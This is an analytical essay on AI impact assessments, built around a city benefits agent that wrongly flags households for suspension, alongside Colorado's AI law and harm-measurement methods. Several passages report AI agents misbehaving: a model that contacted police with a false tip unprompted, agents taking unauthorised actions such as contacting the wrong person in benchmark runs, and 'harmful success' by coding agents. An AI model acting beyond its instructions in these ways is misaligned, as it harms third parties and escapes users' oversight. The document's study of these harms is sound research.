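The August draft also reintroduces some impact assessment after the decision. To judge whether a review is commercially reasonable, the deployer has to consider the severity and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review and its own size. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and its examples treat refusing to renew a lease as such a denial. So a deployer that never forecast the harm would still have to judge its severity, but only after someone complained.

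### When software counts as an influence

For a technology to "materially influence" a decision under the act, its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave two interpretations of the first part. Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the act only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it can fall outside the act if it was not a "substantial factor", for instance because independent information played a significantly larger role.

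In its letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomes the department's choice of Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October. The draft still presumes that an output was influential if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply to a careful official who independently reached the same conclusion as the software.

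The objection is reasonable, but the city, as the deployer, can rebut the presumption by showing that its official studied other evidence about each household and had the knowledge and authority to decide otherwise. It couldn't show this if the official had just clicked through the list. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the official was thinking.

Standard 2 gives deployers a reason to have people review decisions properly before they take effect, which would help the six wrongly flagged households. It also means a household may lose its right to an explanation because the city believes its official judged independently. A tenant who receives no letter can't easily tell whether the official judged independently or the city failed to comply.

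The department held its public hearing on 26 October, and the attorney general has to adopt the final rules by 1 January, the day the duties begin. Business groups asked for more time, and Crenshaw wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department has so far said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

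### Who supported the change

Both industry and advocacy groups supported the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the record of a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, lists supporters including the Colorado Technology Association, the state's hospital association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and two labour organisations were among those who wanted amendments. The record lists no opponents, and the committee advanced the bill by five votes to none.

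The record lists the civil-society groups' positions but not their reasons, so it doesn't show that they thought impact assessments were worthless. They may have preferred a narrower law that would take effect over a broader one that the legislature kept postponing and the federal government was fighting in court.

Polis seems to have been motivated by more than a dislike of assessments. EPIC notes that he also backed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

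Businesses liked the replacement mainly because it imposed fewer duties. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, lists the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care among the old law's most controversial elements. But businesses consider parts of the replacement expensive too. The US Chamber objects to having to name every source of personal data, and to a 15-day deadline for listing all the third parties that hold relevant data. It also complains that the department has published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Without one, it is hard to say how much cheaper notice and appeal would be than a decent assessment.

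EPIC thinks the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements and left people with limited rights. It points out that many industries likely to use the technology are exempt and that individuals can't sue over violations. The act does exempt many health-care organisations from most of its duties, and it treats insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms as already compliant. In October EPIC and two other groups told the department that its draft rules would also let deployers evade responsibility.

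### What the 40 households would get

If the benefits office were in Colorado, the city might first argue that the act doesn't apply, since a deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado" and a city office may not be one. But the act includes public benefits, which suggests that legislators wanted to cover at least some of the organisations that decide on them.

A second exclusion is more worrying. The act's definition of "consequential decision" leaves out activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, and the city could describe a search for undeclared income as fraud prevention. A tenant could answer that stopping a benefit is an eligibility decision, which the act expressly covers. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct. If the city is right, the household gets no explanation or review under the act.

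If the act does apply, timing becomes the main problem. Suppose the city pays the benefit on the second of each month and decides on 1 March to suspend it. The general notice may have been on the city's website for months, but a family can't learn from it that its own payment is about to stop. The family misses its payment on 2 March, and the city has until 31 March to explain why. If the family asks for a review on 31 March, the city has until 15 May to answer under the August draft. By then the family has missed three payments, or €1,800, compared with €1,200 under the two-month appeal the city already offers.

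The same draft partly solves this by requiring the deployer to put the adverse outcome on hold during the review "where possible". If payments resumed on 31 March, the family would miss only €600. But the hold begins only when someone asks for a review, and the city might say that it can't continue payments because it couldn't recover the money from households it had flagged correctly. The hold also wouldn't help a family with an eviction hearing in mid-March.

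Supporters of notice and appeal could fix most of this by requiring the letter to arrive before the payment stops and continuing payments until the appeal ends. Neither step requires predicting the effect on each household. Somebody still has to decide which actions get these protections, since a bank can't give a suspected card thief three weeks' warning. A legislature could decide this for whole categories, such as any benefit that people live on, but that would itself be a rough impact assessment.

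### People who get no letter

A right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision is about. The tenant would receive a letter, but her landlord and children would not. Her appeal may help them indirectly, but if she doesn't appeal, they have no decision of their own to challenge.

Some harms occur without an adverse outcome. A flag left on file can count against a family in other departments even if the family's payments continue, and the act wouldn't require anyone to tell them. The act excludes advertising and search, so a family that never sees an advertisement for an affordable flat has no refusal to contest. The act also wouldn't cover the homicide victim's family in the Philadelphia case, because the false tip to the police wasn't a decision about anyone's access to a service.

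Individual letters can also hide a shared cause, because several of the wrong flags may rest on the same late payroll file but each tenant sees only her own. Under the August draft, a reviewer who suspects a fault may correct the technology and run the decision again. That could protect people flagged later, but the draft doesn't require the city to reopen other suspensions based on the same file. A tenant who doesn't appeal could lose her benefit because of an error the city has already found in her neighbour's case.

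### Liability as another remedy after the fact

Courts can sometimes compensate people who have no decision to appeal. Colorado's new act creates no right to sue over a missing notice, but it preserves existing legal claims. People can still sue developers and deployers for discrimination under state law when the technology materially influenced the decision, and courts divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other are void, so a large supplier can't use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the supplier's discrimination.

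This would help the six households only if the errors were discriminatory, for example if late payroll files mostly affected workers from one ethnic group. An ordinary mistake would leave them with whatever claims they already had.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This is much closer to the Philadelphia case, in which a model contacted the police without being asked. It is less clear that the bill would cover a wrong flag in the benefits office, because the city wants the agent to flag households and the supplier could call a 15% error rate a known limitation. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

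The draft's sponsors would supplement liability by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They have good reason not to rely on liability alone. A tenant who has lost €1,200 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to recover it, and a landlord may never learn that software was involved. Even a claim that succeeds may do so years after the family has lost its flat.

Liability gives companies a stronger reason to prevent harm than notice and appeal do. A developer that expects to pay for its model's mistakes will want to know in advance whom they could hurt and how much that would cost. It may well write an impact assessment for its own use, but would have little reason to show it to the people named in it.

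## Whether the people affected can be identified in advance

Supporters of prior assessment think that organisations would foresee most harms if they looked for them. An organisation can easily predict, for example, that a family will struggle with the rent when its housing benefit stops. Sceptics reply that assessors list the obvious people and miss the rest. Assessors might include the tenant but leave out the landlord, or a stranger whose appeal takes longer because 40 more households have joined the queue.

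Both sides could cite Britain's 2020 exam results. The government cancelled the A-level exams, which largely determine university places, and used an algorithm to predict students' grades instead. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) recount in *AHA!* that 40% of students received lower grades than expected and that the algorithm disproportionately affected poorer students. The government withdrew the grades after protests, but by then families were scrambling to appeal and universities were struggling with unexpected numbers of students. It was easy to predict that some students would get the wrong grade, but the effect on universities was indirect and easier to miss.

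An assessor may overlook a group of people, consider them but not see how the action could hurt them, or see the possible harm but dismiss it as unlikely. Each failure needs a different remedy. A city that forgets about landlords needs a more complete list of the people affected. If it lists landlords but doesn't realise that some of them pay a mortgage out of the rent, it needs to talk to landlords. If it knows this but assumes that such landlords are rare, it needs to find out how many there are.

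### A procedure for finding affected parties

Forgetting a group is the easiest failure to prevent, because an assessor can work through a fixed list of relationships. For software that screens job applicants, Buçinca and colleagues listed the applicant, other current and future applicants, the hiring manager, the company, the developers, the applicant's family and friends, and applicants from various demographic groups. They also asked what would happen if the software kept making the same mistake. The table turns these ideas into six questions and answers them for the 40 suspensions.

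| Question | Answer for the 40 suspensions | Where the city could look |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested the action? | The benefits office, and the official who approves the list and may take the blame for mistakes | The task record |
| Whom does it act on? | The tenants of 40 households, six of which declared everything | The agent's list |
| Who depends on those people? | Children, landlords, and relatives who may have to lend money | Benefit files, tenancy agreements, a call to the household |
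| Who competes for the same resource? | People already waiting for an appeal, and families seeking emergency housing | The appeals and housing offices |
| Which groups does it hit harder? | Possibly people with several jobs, or whose employers send payroll files late | Past flags, sorted by employer and type of work |
| Who suffers if it happens repeatedly? | Households flagged again after winning an appeal, and tenants on benefits whom landlords start to turn away | A year's flags, landlords' associations |

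Assessors are especially likely to forget people who compete for the same resource, because the action never touches their records. In an interview with Buçinca and colleagues, one specialist said that other job applicants are "very easily forgotten about". In the benefits office, 40 suspensions could lead to dozens of appeals, and everyone already in the queue would wait longer.

The harm from repeated errors is easy to miss because each batch looks tolerable by itself. If the agent proposes 40 suspensions a week and six are wrong, that makes 312 wrong proposals a year. A landlord may put up with one late payment but stop letting to people on benefits after the third.

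The assessor should go through the questions twice, once for wrong flags and once for missed ones. Failing to flag undeclared income can also harm the household, because the overpayment grows every month and the city may later reclaim all of it.

The procedure also needs a stopping point, because harm to the landlord can spread to the landlord's bank and then to the bank's shareholders. A reasonable rule is to stop when the harm becomes too small or too thinly spread to affect the decision. Under that rule, a landlord who rents out a single flat would stay on the list, but the shareholders would not.

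Before deployment, the people affected can mostly be identified only by role, such as "landlords". The city can add names once it has this week's list. Asking who might be affected by Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police would have identified anyone the police might have questioned because of it, as well as the victim's family.

### Asking people and models to imagine harms

An assessor with a complete list of groups still has to work out how the action could hurt each one. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether online workers and a language model could help with that. For each combination of a stakeholder and a type of error, their tool wrote a short scenario that asked the reader to imagine being that person and explain how the error might harm them. Across five uses of AI, including hiring and loan applications, they collected 4,113 answers from 98 paid workers and GPT-3, which is now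 long out of date.

Only 7% of the answers were judged meaningless. The workers' answers also covered different harms from GPT-3's. In the loan scenario, the workers' answers covered an average of 9 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3's covered 10.3, but together they covered 13.7.

Nine responsible-AI specialists then reviewed the results, and all of them found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about the stress on content moderators. Some worried that teams would copy the answers into a form without thinking, and that someone would have to sort through them all, since the tool had produced an average of more than 800 per use.

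This is good evidence that structured prompts widen the search, but weaker evidence that they improve forecasts. A harm counted as "meaningful" if it was plausible, and nobody checked whether any of the harms occurred. The scenarios about repeated errors also produced much the same kinds of harm as the single-error ones. The researchers suspect that the difference in wording was too slight, since one version mentioned "a post" and the other "posts". A city that wants people to think about repetition should probably give them the figure of 312 wrong flags a year.

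In *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) built a public version of the tool, AFRIA, because the original's code was not available. They generated 2,189 answers for the same five uses with GPT-3.5-turbo and no human workers. About 9% of the scenarios made no sense. Of the answers based on the rest, 93.7% contained a meaningful harm, so about 85% of all answers were usable.

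AFRIA did much worse when asked which fundamental rights each harm affected. Only 58.2% of its answers were meaningful, in a smaller sample of 168. One answer treated discrimination against job applicants as a violation of the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination. This misidentifies who is affected, which would be a serious mistake in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a city would still need someone to check for them.

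*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) concluded that impact assessment forms can encourage people to imagine harms and ways to reduce them. It describes a classroom study in which teams completed one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot.

However, people who complete these forms at work seem to find it hard to say how a system would affect third parties. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) designed a form over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The experts said that existing forms often miss effects on people other than a system's direct users or subjects. The practitioners agreed that these effects mattered but struggled to say what they would be.

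The final template therefore groups risks by where they come from: the technology, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society. Practitioners found this easier than listing risks for each kind of stakeholder. Another 13 practitioners and experts gave the template average scores of about 4 out of 5 on completeness, breadth and adaptability. But grouping risks this way may also make it easier to leave someone out. The template includes a question about who is on the receiving end of the system, but an assessor could answer "tenants" and describe every later risk without mentioning a landlord.

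### Forecasts compared with recorded harms

More recent work compares predicted risks with what went wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers describe in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It compares these with a repository of 967 risks identified by researchers and with 869 incidents in a public database, most of them known from news reports.

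| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | Not compared here | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | Not compared here | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The two risks developers worried about most accounted for about half of the recorded incidents, which supports the view that people can foresee a lot. Malicious use is evidence against that view, because fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents and developers rarely mentioned such misuse. Many developers had not tried very hard to foresee risks. Of the 64,116 documents with a section on risks, about 85% contained no real information about them, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unchanged.

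The comparison is rough, because it covers categories and can't show whether anyone predicted a particular incident. News reports also favour dramatic cases such as deepfake scams over slow ones such as a family falling behind with the rent. Developers who publish a general model often don't know who will use it, whereas the city knows exactly what its agent is for. Still, the gap suggests it would be useful for the city to assess the risk of fraud as well as the agent's own errors. For example, a fraudster could call tenants, pretend to be from the benefits office and offer to restore their payments for a fee.

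Showing assessors what went wrong elsewhere might help. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches a new product with similar past incidents from a collection of 2,034. A language model acting as judge preferred the tool's suggestions to those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons. This figure measures how relevant the suggestions look rather than whether the harm later occurs.

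The first version of the tool, which was designed to anticipate harm, compared products and incidents on eight features. One was the intended user, but none covered other people the product might affect. The researchers added "vulnerable groups" and 12 other features only after a study in which 21 people familiar with AI used the tool.

### Harms that assessors think unlikely

An assessor may think of a harm but leave it out because it seems improbable. People disagree a lot about how likely a harm is. *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool for people who build AI applications, collected 895 harms from 42 participants and had three raters judge how likely each was. The three raters gave three different answers about how likely an email tool was to leak data from other users' messages.

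It probably also matters who judges. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners but only 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. This doesn't show which group is right, and a general opinion of AI is not a prediction about housing benefit. But the gap suggests that a team of only developers could dismiss a harm that tenants would take seriously.

Risk specialists may err in the other direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that its participants have no track record as forecasters. It cites research in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did "superforecasters", people who have repeatedly predicted events accurately.

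The city has suspended benefits before, so its records could show how many of those households fell into arrears or lost their homes. Using those records would be better than choosing between optimists and pessimists. Comparing forecasts with results is also part of auditing an assessment.

### Whether agents foresee their own side effects

When an agent works quickly, the only assessor available may be the agent itself or another model. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a very basic form of foresight by showing four models a small set of database records and a search filter, then asking which records the filter would match. If an agent used the same filter to stop payments, the matching records would identify the people affected.

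An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. GPT-5.5 was right 92.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 85.1%, deepseek-reasoner 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.1%. All except deepseek-reasoner had helped write the 300 questions, and they got between 10% and 31% of their own questions wrong. A model can therefore write a valid command and still fail to identify everyone it will affect.

These questions were harder than ordinary office work because each combined several known pitfalls of one database program. For example, a search for records with an empty field also finds records that don't have the field. A benefits agent searching for households with an empty income entry could therefore suspend families whom the office had never asked about income.

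In 63% of its wrong answers, Opus 4.8 listed too few records, which would make an action look safer than it was. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they usually listed too many.

A simple remedy is to run the filter as a search before using it to change anything. With a tool for this, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly. Gemini's score rose to 92.1%, but on 28% of the questions it never ran the filter as written. The city would do better to have the payment system run the agent's exact filter and show the resulting list to an official. The list would show which accounts the agent is about to suspend, but not which children and landlords depend on them.

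Predicting later consequences is harder. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a model that forecasts what an agent's next action will lead to. When the forecast could block actions in digital office tasks, all four agents became safer. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score, for example, rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Blocking also made the average task use about six times as much text processing, which AI companies usually charge for. When the agents could consult the forecast but ignore it, two of the four became less safe. Results in simulated household chores were mixed.

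The forecasts were often accurate overall because most actions were harmless, but they missed many of the risky ones. They also tended to be worse for later steps. In one test, replacing the forecast's content with irrelevant text raised the agent Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered its completion score by 10.5. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains.

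Other tests measure the side effects agents cause, without asking them for a prediction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% for the rest. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes the task but also causes unintended harm. The user may not notice, because the task appears to have gone well.

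None of this tests whether an agent would think of the landlord. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, finds that safety tests generally focus on harm to the user who gives the instructions and seldom cover people who never interact with the agent. The design of *World Agent* (2026) could fill this gap. The agent must submit a prediction together with its action, before it sees any results, and the prediction must cover everything that changes in a simulated world, including changes the agent didn't directly cause. A version that simulated tenants, landlords and an appeals queue would come much closer to testing an impact assessment.

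### What consultation can find, and what it costs

Consultation is most useful for finding harms that nobody in the office has imagined. Tenants know which bills they would leave unpaid, whom they would borrow from, and how a letter about undeclared income would feel to someone who had declared everything. In *Particip-AI* (2024), members of the public named economic effects most often among harms from poor performance (33.6%), and social and psychological effects most often among harms from misuse (35.3%). A benefits office that considered only money would miss many of the harms people expect.

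Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, distinguish active stakeholders, who build or run a system, from passive ones, who live with its results. They argue that experts may narrow the range of harms considered, while laypeople can point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. In their study, lay participants and a language model judged scenarios about hiring and disease diagnosis, and the harms people expected varied with the setting.

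This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because most of the participants were imagining somebody else's situation. Buçinca and colleagues asked workers in their study whether an AI system had ever harmed them, and only 15% of those who answered believed one had. The participants who improved Tang and colleagues' tool knew about AI, but the researchers hadn't selected them for being affected by the products. A stronger study would compare assessments made with and without affected people, then check which ones predicted more of the harm that followed.

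Consultation helps less with forgotten groups, since the city can't invite people it hasn't thought of. But it can ask everyone it does consult who else the suspensions would hurt. Bogucka and colleagues similarly recruited many of their participants by having each suggest others. The six questions in the table should come first, though, because they take less work.

When a harm seems unlikely, the people affected can correct false assumptions, such as the idea that most families have savings to cover two months' rent. But a dozen tenants are too few to establish how often suspensions lead to eviction, and those with a bad experience are more likely to attend.

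People's views also have to reach whoever makes the decision. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno propose judging an assessment process by asking whether outsiders can comment on the findings and whether the organisation has to tell them what it did with their comments. A city whose only consultation is one meeting, held before it writes anything, would meet neither criterion.

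The cost is moderate for a system-level assessment. Buçinca and colleagues paid their online workers about $15 an hour and had to collect about 40% of the answers again because they were poor. A meeting with tenants should produce better answers but takes more organising. If the city paid 12 people €25 an hour for two hours, it would spend €600, the same as one household's monthly benefit. Staff time, interpreters and childcare could easily cost several times that, but the results would apply to every suspension that year.

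The city can't hold a meeting for each weekly list, but calling each household before its payment stops would serve part of the same purpose. It shouldn't call the landlords, because a landlord who learns that the city suspects a tenant of hiding income may end the tenancy. The city should instead consult landlords as a group before launch, without naming anyone.

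## Whether the size of the harm can be measured

Once the city knows whom the suspensions could hurt, it has to judge how badly. It can estimate an average loss in euros or evictions, rate the effect on each right from low to very high, or set a limit on harm that it won't exceed for any saving. These methods can lead to different decisions about the same 40 households, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

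Suppose the city could either stop the payments now or give 14 days' notice and keep paying in the meantime. Assume that notice would give four of the six wrongly flagged households time to prove they declared everything, and that a household that goes two months without the benefit has a 5% risk of eviction. Both assumptions are invented, but a city could replace them with figures from its own records.

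| | Suspend now | Give 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly suspended | 6 | 2 |
| Money wrongly withheld over two months | €7,200 | €2,400 |
| Expected wrongful evictions | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful eviction | 26% | 10% |
| Extra payments to the 34 households rightly flagged | None | About €10,200 |

### Expected harm

To calculate expected harm, an assessor multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the loss it would bring, then adds up the results:

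expected harm = (probability 1 × loss 1) + (probability 2 × loss 2) + …

Six households with a 5% risk each give 0.3 expected evictions, or about three across ten batches like this one. Each household has a 95% chance of keeping its home, so the chance that all six do is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance that at least one family loses its home. With only two wrongly suspended households, that chance is about 10%.

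The expected number is more useful for planning. Without notice, the agent's 312 wrong flags a year would lead to about 16 wrongful evictions, compared with five with notice. The 26% figure is more useful to an official deciding on this week's list, but it assumes that one family's eviction doesn't make another's more likely. If all six families rented from one landlord who would evict either all of them or none, the chance of any eviction would be only 5%. The expected number would still be 0.3, because that would be a 5% chance of six evictions at once.

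The city can also use expected harm to compare the two options in euros. Giving notice costs about €10,200 in extra payments, but it prevents €4,800 from being wrongly withheld and avoids an expected 0.2 evictions. If a euro wrongly withheld counts the same as a euro wrongly paid, the net cost of notice is €5,400, so notice is worthwhile if avoiding one eviction is worth more than €27,000. Officials who value it at less than that would suspend immediately.

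That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The four households would get their €4,800 back after a successful appeal, so an accountant might treat it as a delay rather than a loss, which would raise the threshold to €51,000. The eviction risk matters even more, since the threshold would rise from €27,000 to €135,000 if the risk were 1% instead of 5%, and fall to €9,000 if it were 15%. The city's records of past suspensions could narrow the range.

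They can't determine what a home is worth, though. The city can add up the cost of emergency housing, but that total leaves out most of what losing the home means to the family. This is one reason the United Nations guide says a low probability can't offset a grave harm.

### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Many organisations avoid putting a price on harm by using an ordinal scale, which ranks harms but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. "High" is worse than "medium", but it could be twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

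Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 and multiplying likelihood by severity can give very different harms the same score. An unlikely (2) but very severe (4) harm scores 8, and so does a very likely (4) but moderate (2) one. In the benefits office, the first might be a family losing its home, and the second a longer wait for everybody already in the appeals queue.

The ranking also depends on which numbers the assessor uses. A harm rated 3 for both likelihood and severity scores 9, which puts it above the lost home at 8. But the assessor could instead number the severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, since that keeps them in the same order. The first harm would still score 9, but the lost home would score 20, so the ranking would reverse even though neither harm had changed.

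Multiplying likelihood by severity is legitimate if the numbers stand for real quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows assessors to define each level in words or in figures. One example cell covers a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and a severity between one and ten deaths or the equivalent in injuries. Multiplying these gives a meaningful but coarse result, because the expected toll within that cell ranges from 0.00001 to 0.001 deaths a year, a hundredfold difference.

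Words used to rate harm, such as "severe", need definitions too. The New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, on Digital.govt.nz, warns that without definitions people can't rate a risk accurately and readers can't tell why it got its rating. It tells organisations to use an approved quantitative method if they have one. A benefits office could define "severe" as leaving a household unable to pay a month's rent, and two officials could each check that separately.

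A rating can be defined and still measure the wrong thing. SCSP, an American think tank, offers regulators a list of harms and benefits to rate from 1 to 5. One category covers unfair loss of housing, jobs and benefits. A system gets a 5 in that category if nobody has addressed bias at any stage of its development, and a 1 if somebody has dealt with it adequately. This rates the developer's effort more than what a household would lose. Regulators also choose their own weights, so they could disagree on whether the benefit of detecting fraud outweighs the harm of a false accusation.

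### A separate level for each right

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method that avoids this arithmetic. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, wrote the note in May for the European Commission's research directorate. It advises researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their proposals, but it is not official EU guidance.

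The assessor gives each affected right its own level of low, medium, high or very high. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the level depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how grave it is and how hard it is to repair. The last three closely match the United Nations' tests of scope, scale and remediability.

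In an earlier article on the method, Mantelero has assessors combine these ratings using four-by-four tables. One table combines the probability of harm with the number of people exposed to give a likelihood. Another combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it to give a severity. A third turns likelihood and severity into a level for that right. Because assessors look up the result instead of multiplying, whoever writes the tables can rank an unlikely loss of a home above a very likely delay. That ranking is still a value judgement, but anyone can see and dispute it.

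The city's ratings might look like this:

| Right (invented ratings) | Suspend now | Give 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Social and housing assistance | High | Medium |
| Respect for home and family life | High | High |
| Effective remedy | Very high | Medium |
| Protection of personal data | Low | Low |

Averaging would hide the worst of these. If the levels counted from 1 to 4, the average for suspending now would be 2.75, which is close to high. If the assessor then added four rights that the suspensions barely affect, each rated low, the average would fall below 1.9, which is less than medium, although no household would be better off. Mantelero refuses to average because good protection of one right doesn't make up for damage to another. In an earlier article, he criticises Canada's score for the same reason, along with a version of HUDERIA that predates the one adopted in November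 2024.

Keeping the rights separate also makes it harder to overlook some of them. Rijo reports that, according to the note, data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice. An annex therefore gives examples of how AI can affect the rights in 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

But the levels are too coarse to show some real improvements. Giving notice cuts the expected number of wrongful evictions by two thirds, yet the rating for home and family life stays high, because two families could still lose their homes and a lost home is hard to replace. The method also has no rule for choosing between rights. The office could catch more errors by calling employers. This would protect people's benefits, but it would also tell employers that the city suspects their staff. An official would have to decide whether that was worth it and explain why.

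### The Catalan tool

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) offers a model based on the same approach, developed by a working group led by Mantelero. The model is intended for assessments under Article 27 of the AI Act, but the Authority says any organisation designing or using AI can apply it. DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), Mantelero's own project page, lists trials in education, worker management, access to healthcare, and welfare services.

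In October 2026 the authority turned the model into a free program that runs on the user's own computer. The user describes the system, selects the rights it affects, gives four ratings for each right, and lists measures to reduce the harm (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports the result as a report.

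The main difference from a single set of ratings is the recalculation, which would let the city compare the risk to each right before and after adding the notice. It also credits safeguards better than Canada's score, in which good record-keeping can help lower the level of a system that causes evictions. With separate ratings, a safeguard should lower the rating only for a right it protects. However, the user also decides how much each safeguard helps, so the city could promise a notice and lower its ratings before finding out whether tenants reply to it. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

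DigiMed reports that, at least for the first round, people with a suitable background could complete the assessment with limited effort and without a long checklist. This ease matters for adoption, but it doesn't show that two teams would rate the same right at the same level. The three raters in *Farsight* couldn't agree on the likelihood of a single data leak. The authority could test its own tool fairly easily by having several teams rate the benefits agent independently.

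### Limits that no saving can offset

The city could also set a hard limit, such as keeping the chance of a wrongful eviction in any weekly batch below 10%. Suspending now would fail at 26%, while giving notice would pass narrowly at 9.75% before rounding. Applying this limit wouldn't require the €10,200 figure or putting a price on a home.

Somebody still has to choose the limit. A limit of zero would prevent the city from ever stopping a payment, because every suspension carries some risk of a mistake. A limit for each batch is easy to get around, even by accident. If the city spread the six wrongly flagged households over three weeks, two at a time, each batch would pass at 9.75%, but the chance of at least one eviction across all six would still be 26%.

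A yearly limit closes that gap, but it has to cap the number of wrongful evictions rather than the chance that any occur. Even with notice, 104 households a year would wrongly lose their benefit, so at least one wrongful eviction would be practically certain.

Limits on what the city does are often simpler. The city could rule that no payment stops until an official has spoken to the household or two attempts to reach it have failed. An official can check whether the rule was followed without estimating any probability. The city could then use expected harm to choose among the options that comply.

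### Harm compared with what

Every figure so far depends on a comparison. The €7,200 is the difference between what the six households receive and what the law entitles them to. Compared with continuing every payment, the suspensions take a total of €48,000 from all 40 households over two months.

The same choice affects the count of evictions. If the 34 rightly flagged households also have a 5% risk each, the city should expect 1.7 evictions among them, with an 83% chance of at least one. A tenant who hid income isn't owed the money, but her children would still lose their home if she were evicted. An assessment that reports 0.3 expected evictions gives the correct figure for wrongful evictions but leaves out 85% of all the evictions expected.

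Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition of harm using causal models. It compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under a default action:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), given what happened

U stands for how well off the person is. Nobody can observe what the default would have led to, so the formula averages over the possibilities, using everything known about the case. The "max(0, …)" counts a loss in full and a gain as zero, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

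Two actions can have the same average result and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an illness kills half the people who catch it. Drug A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 20% die. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The death rates are equal, but drug A leaves nobody worse off, while half of the people drug B kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment. When Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to drug doses, using a model learned from trial data, they found doses that were just as effective as those chosen by average effect and much less harmful.

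In the benefits office, the natural default might be the caseworkers who did the job before the agent. Suppose they would have wrongly suspended eight of these 40 households, including two of the six that the agent wrongly suspended. The agent made two fewer errors overall, but it harmed four households that the caseworkers would have left alone, costing them €4,800, while it spared six others. The city may well decide that this is a good trade, but the four households have a complaint that isn't visible in the net figure.

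*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) turns this comparison into a hard limit. It concerns software that narrows the list of answers an expert chooses from. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. The organisation chooses a maximum average rate of such harm, and the method searches for settings that stay below it. If the city set a similar limit of 5%, the agent would exceed it, because four of 40 is 10%.

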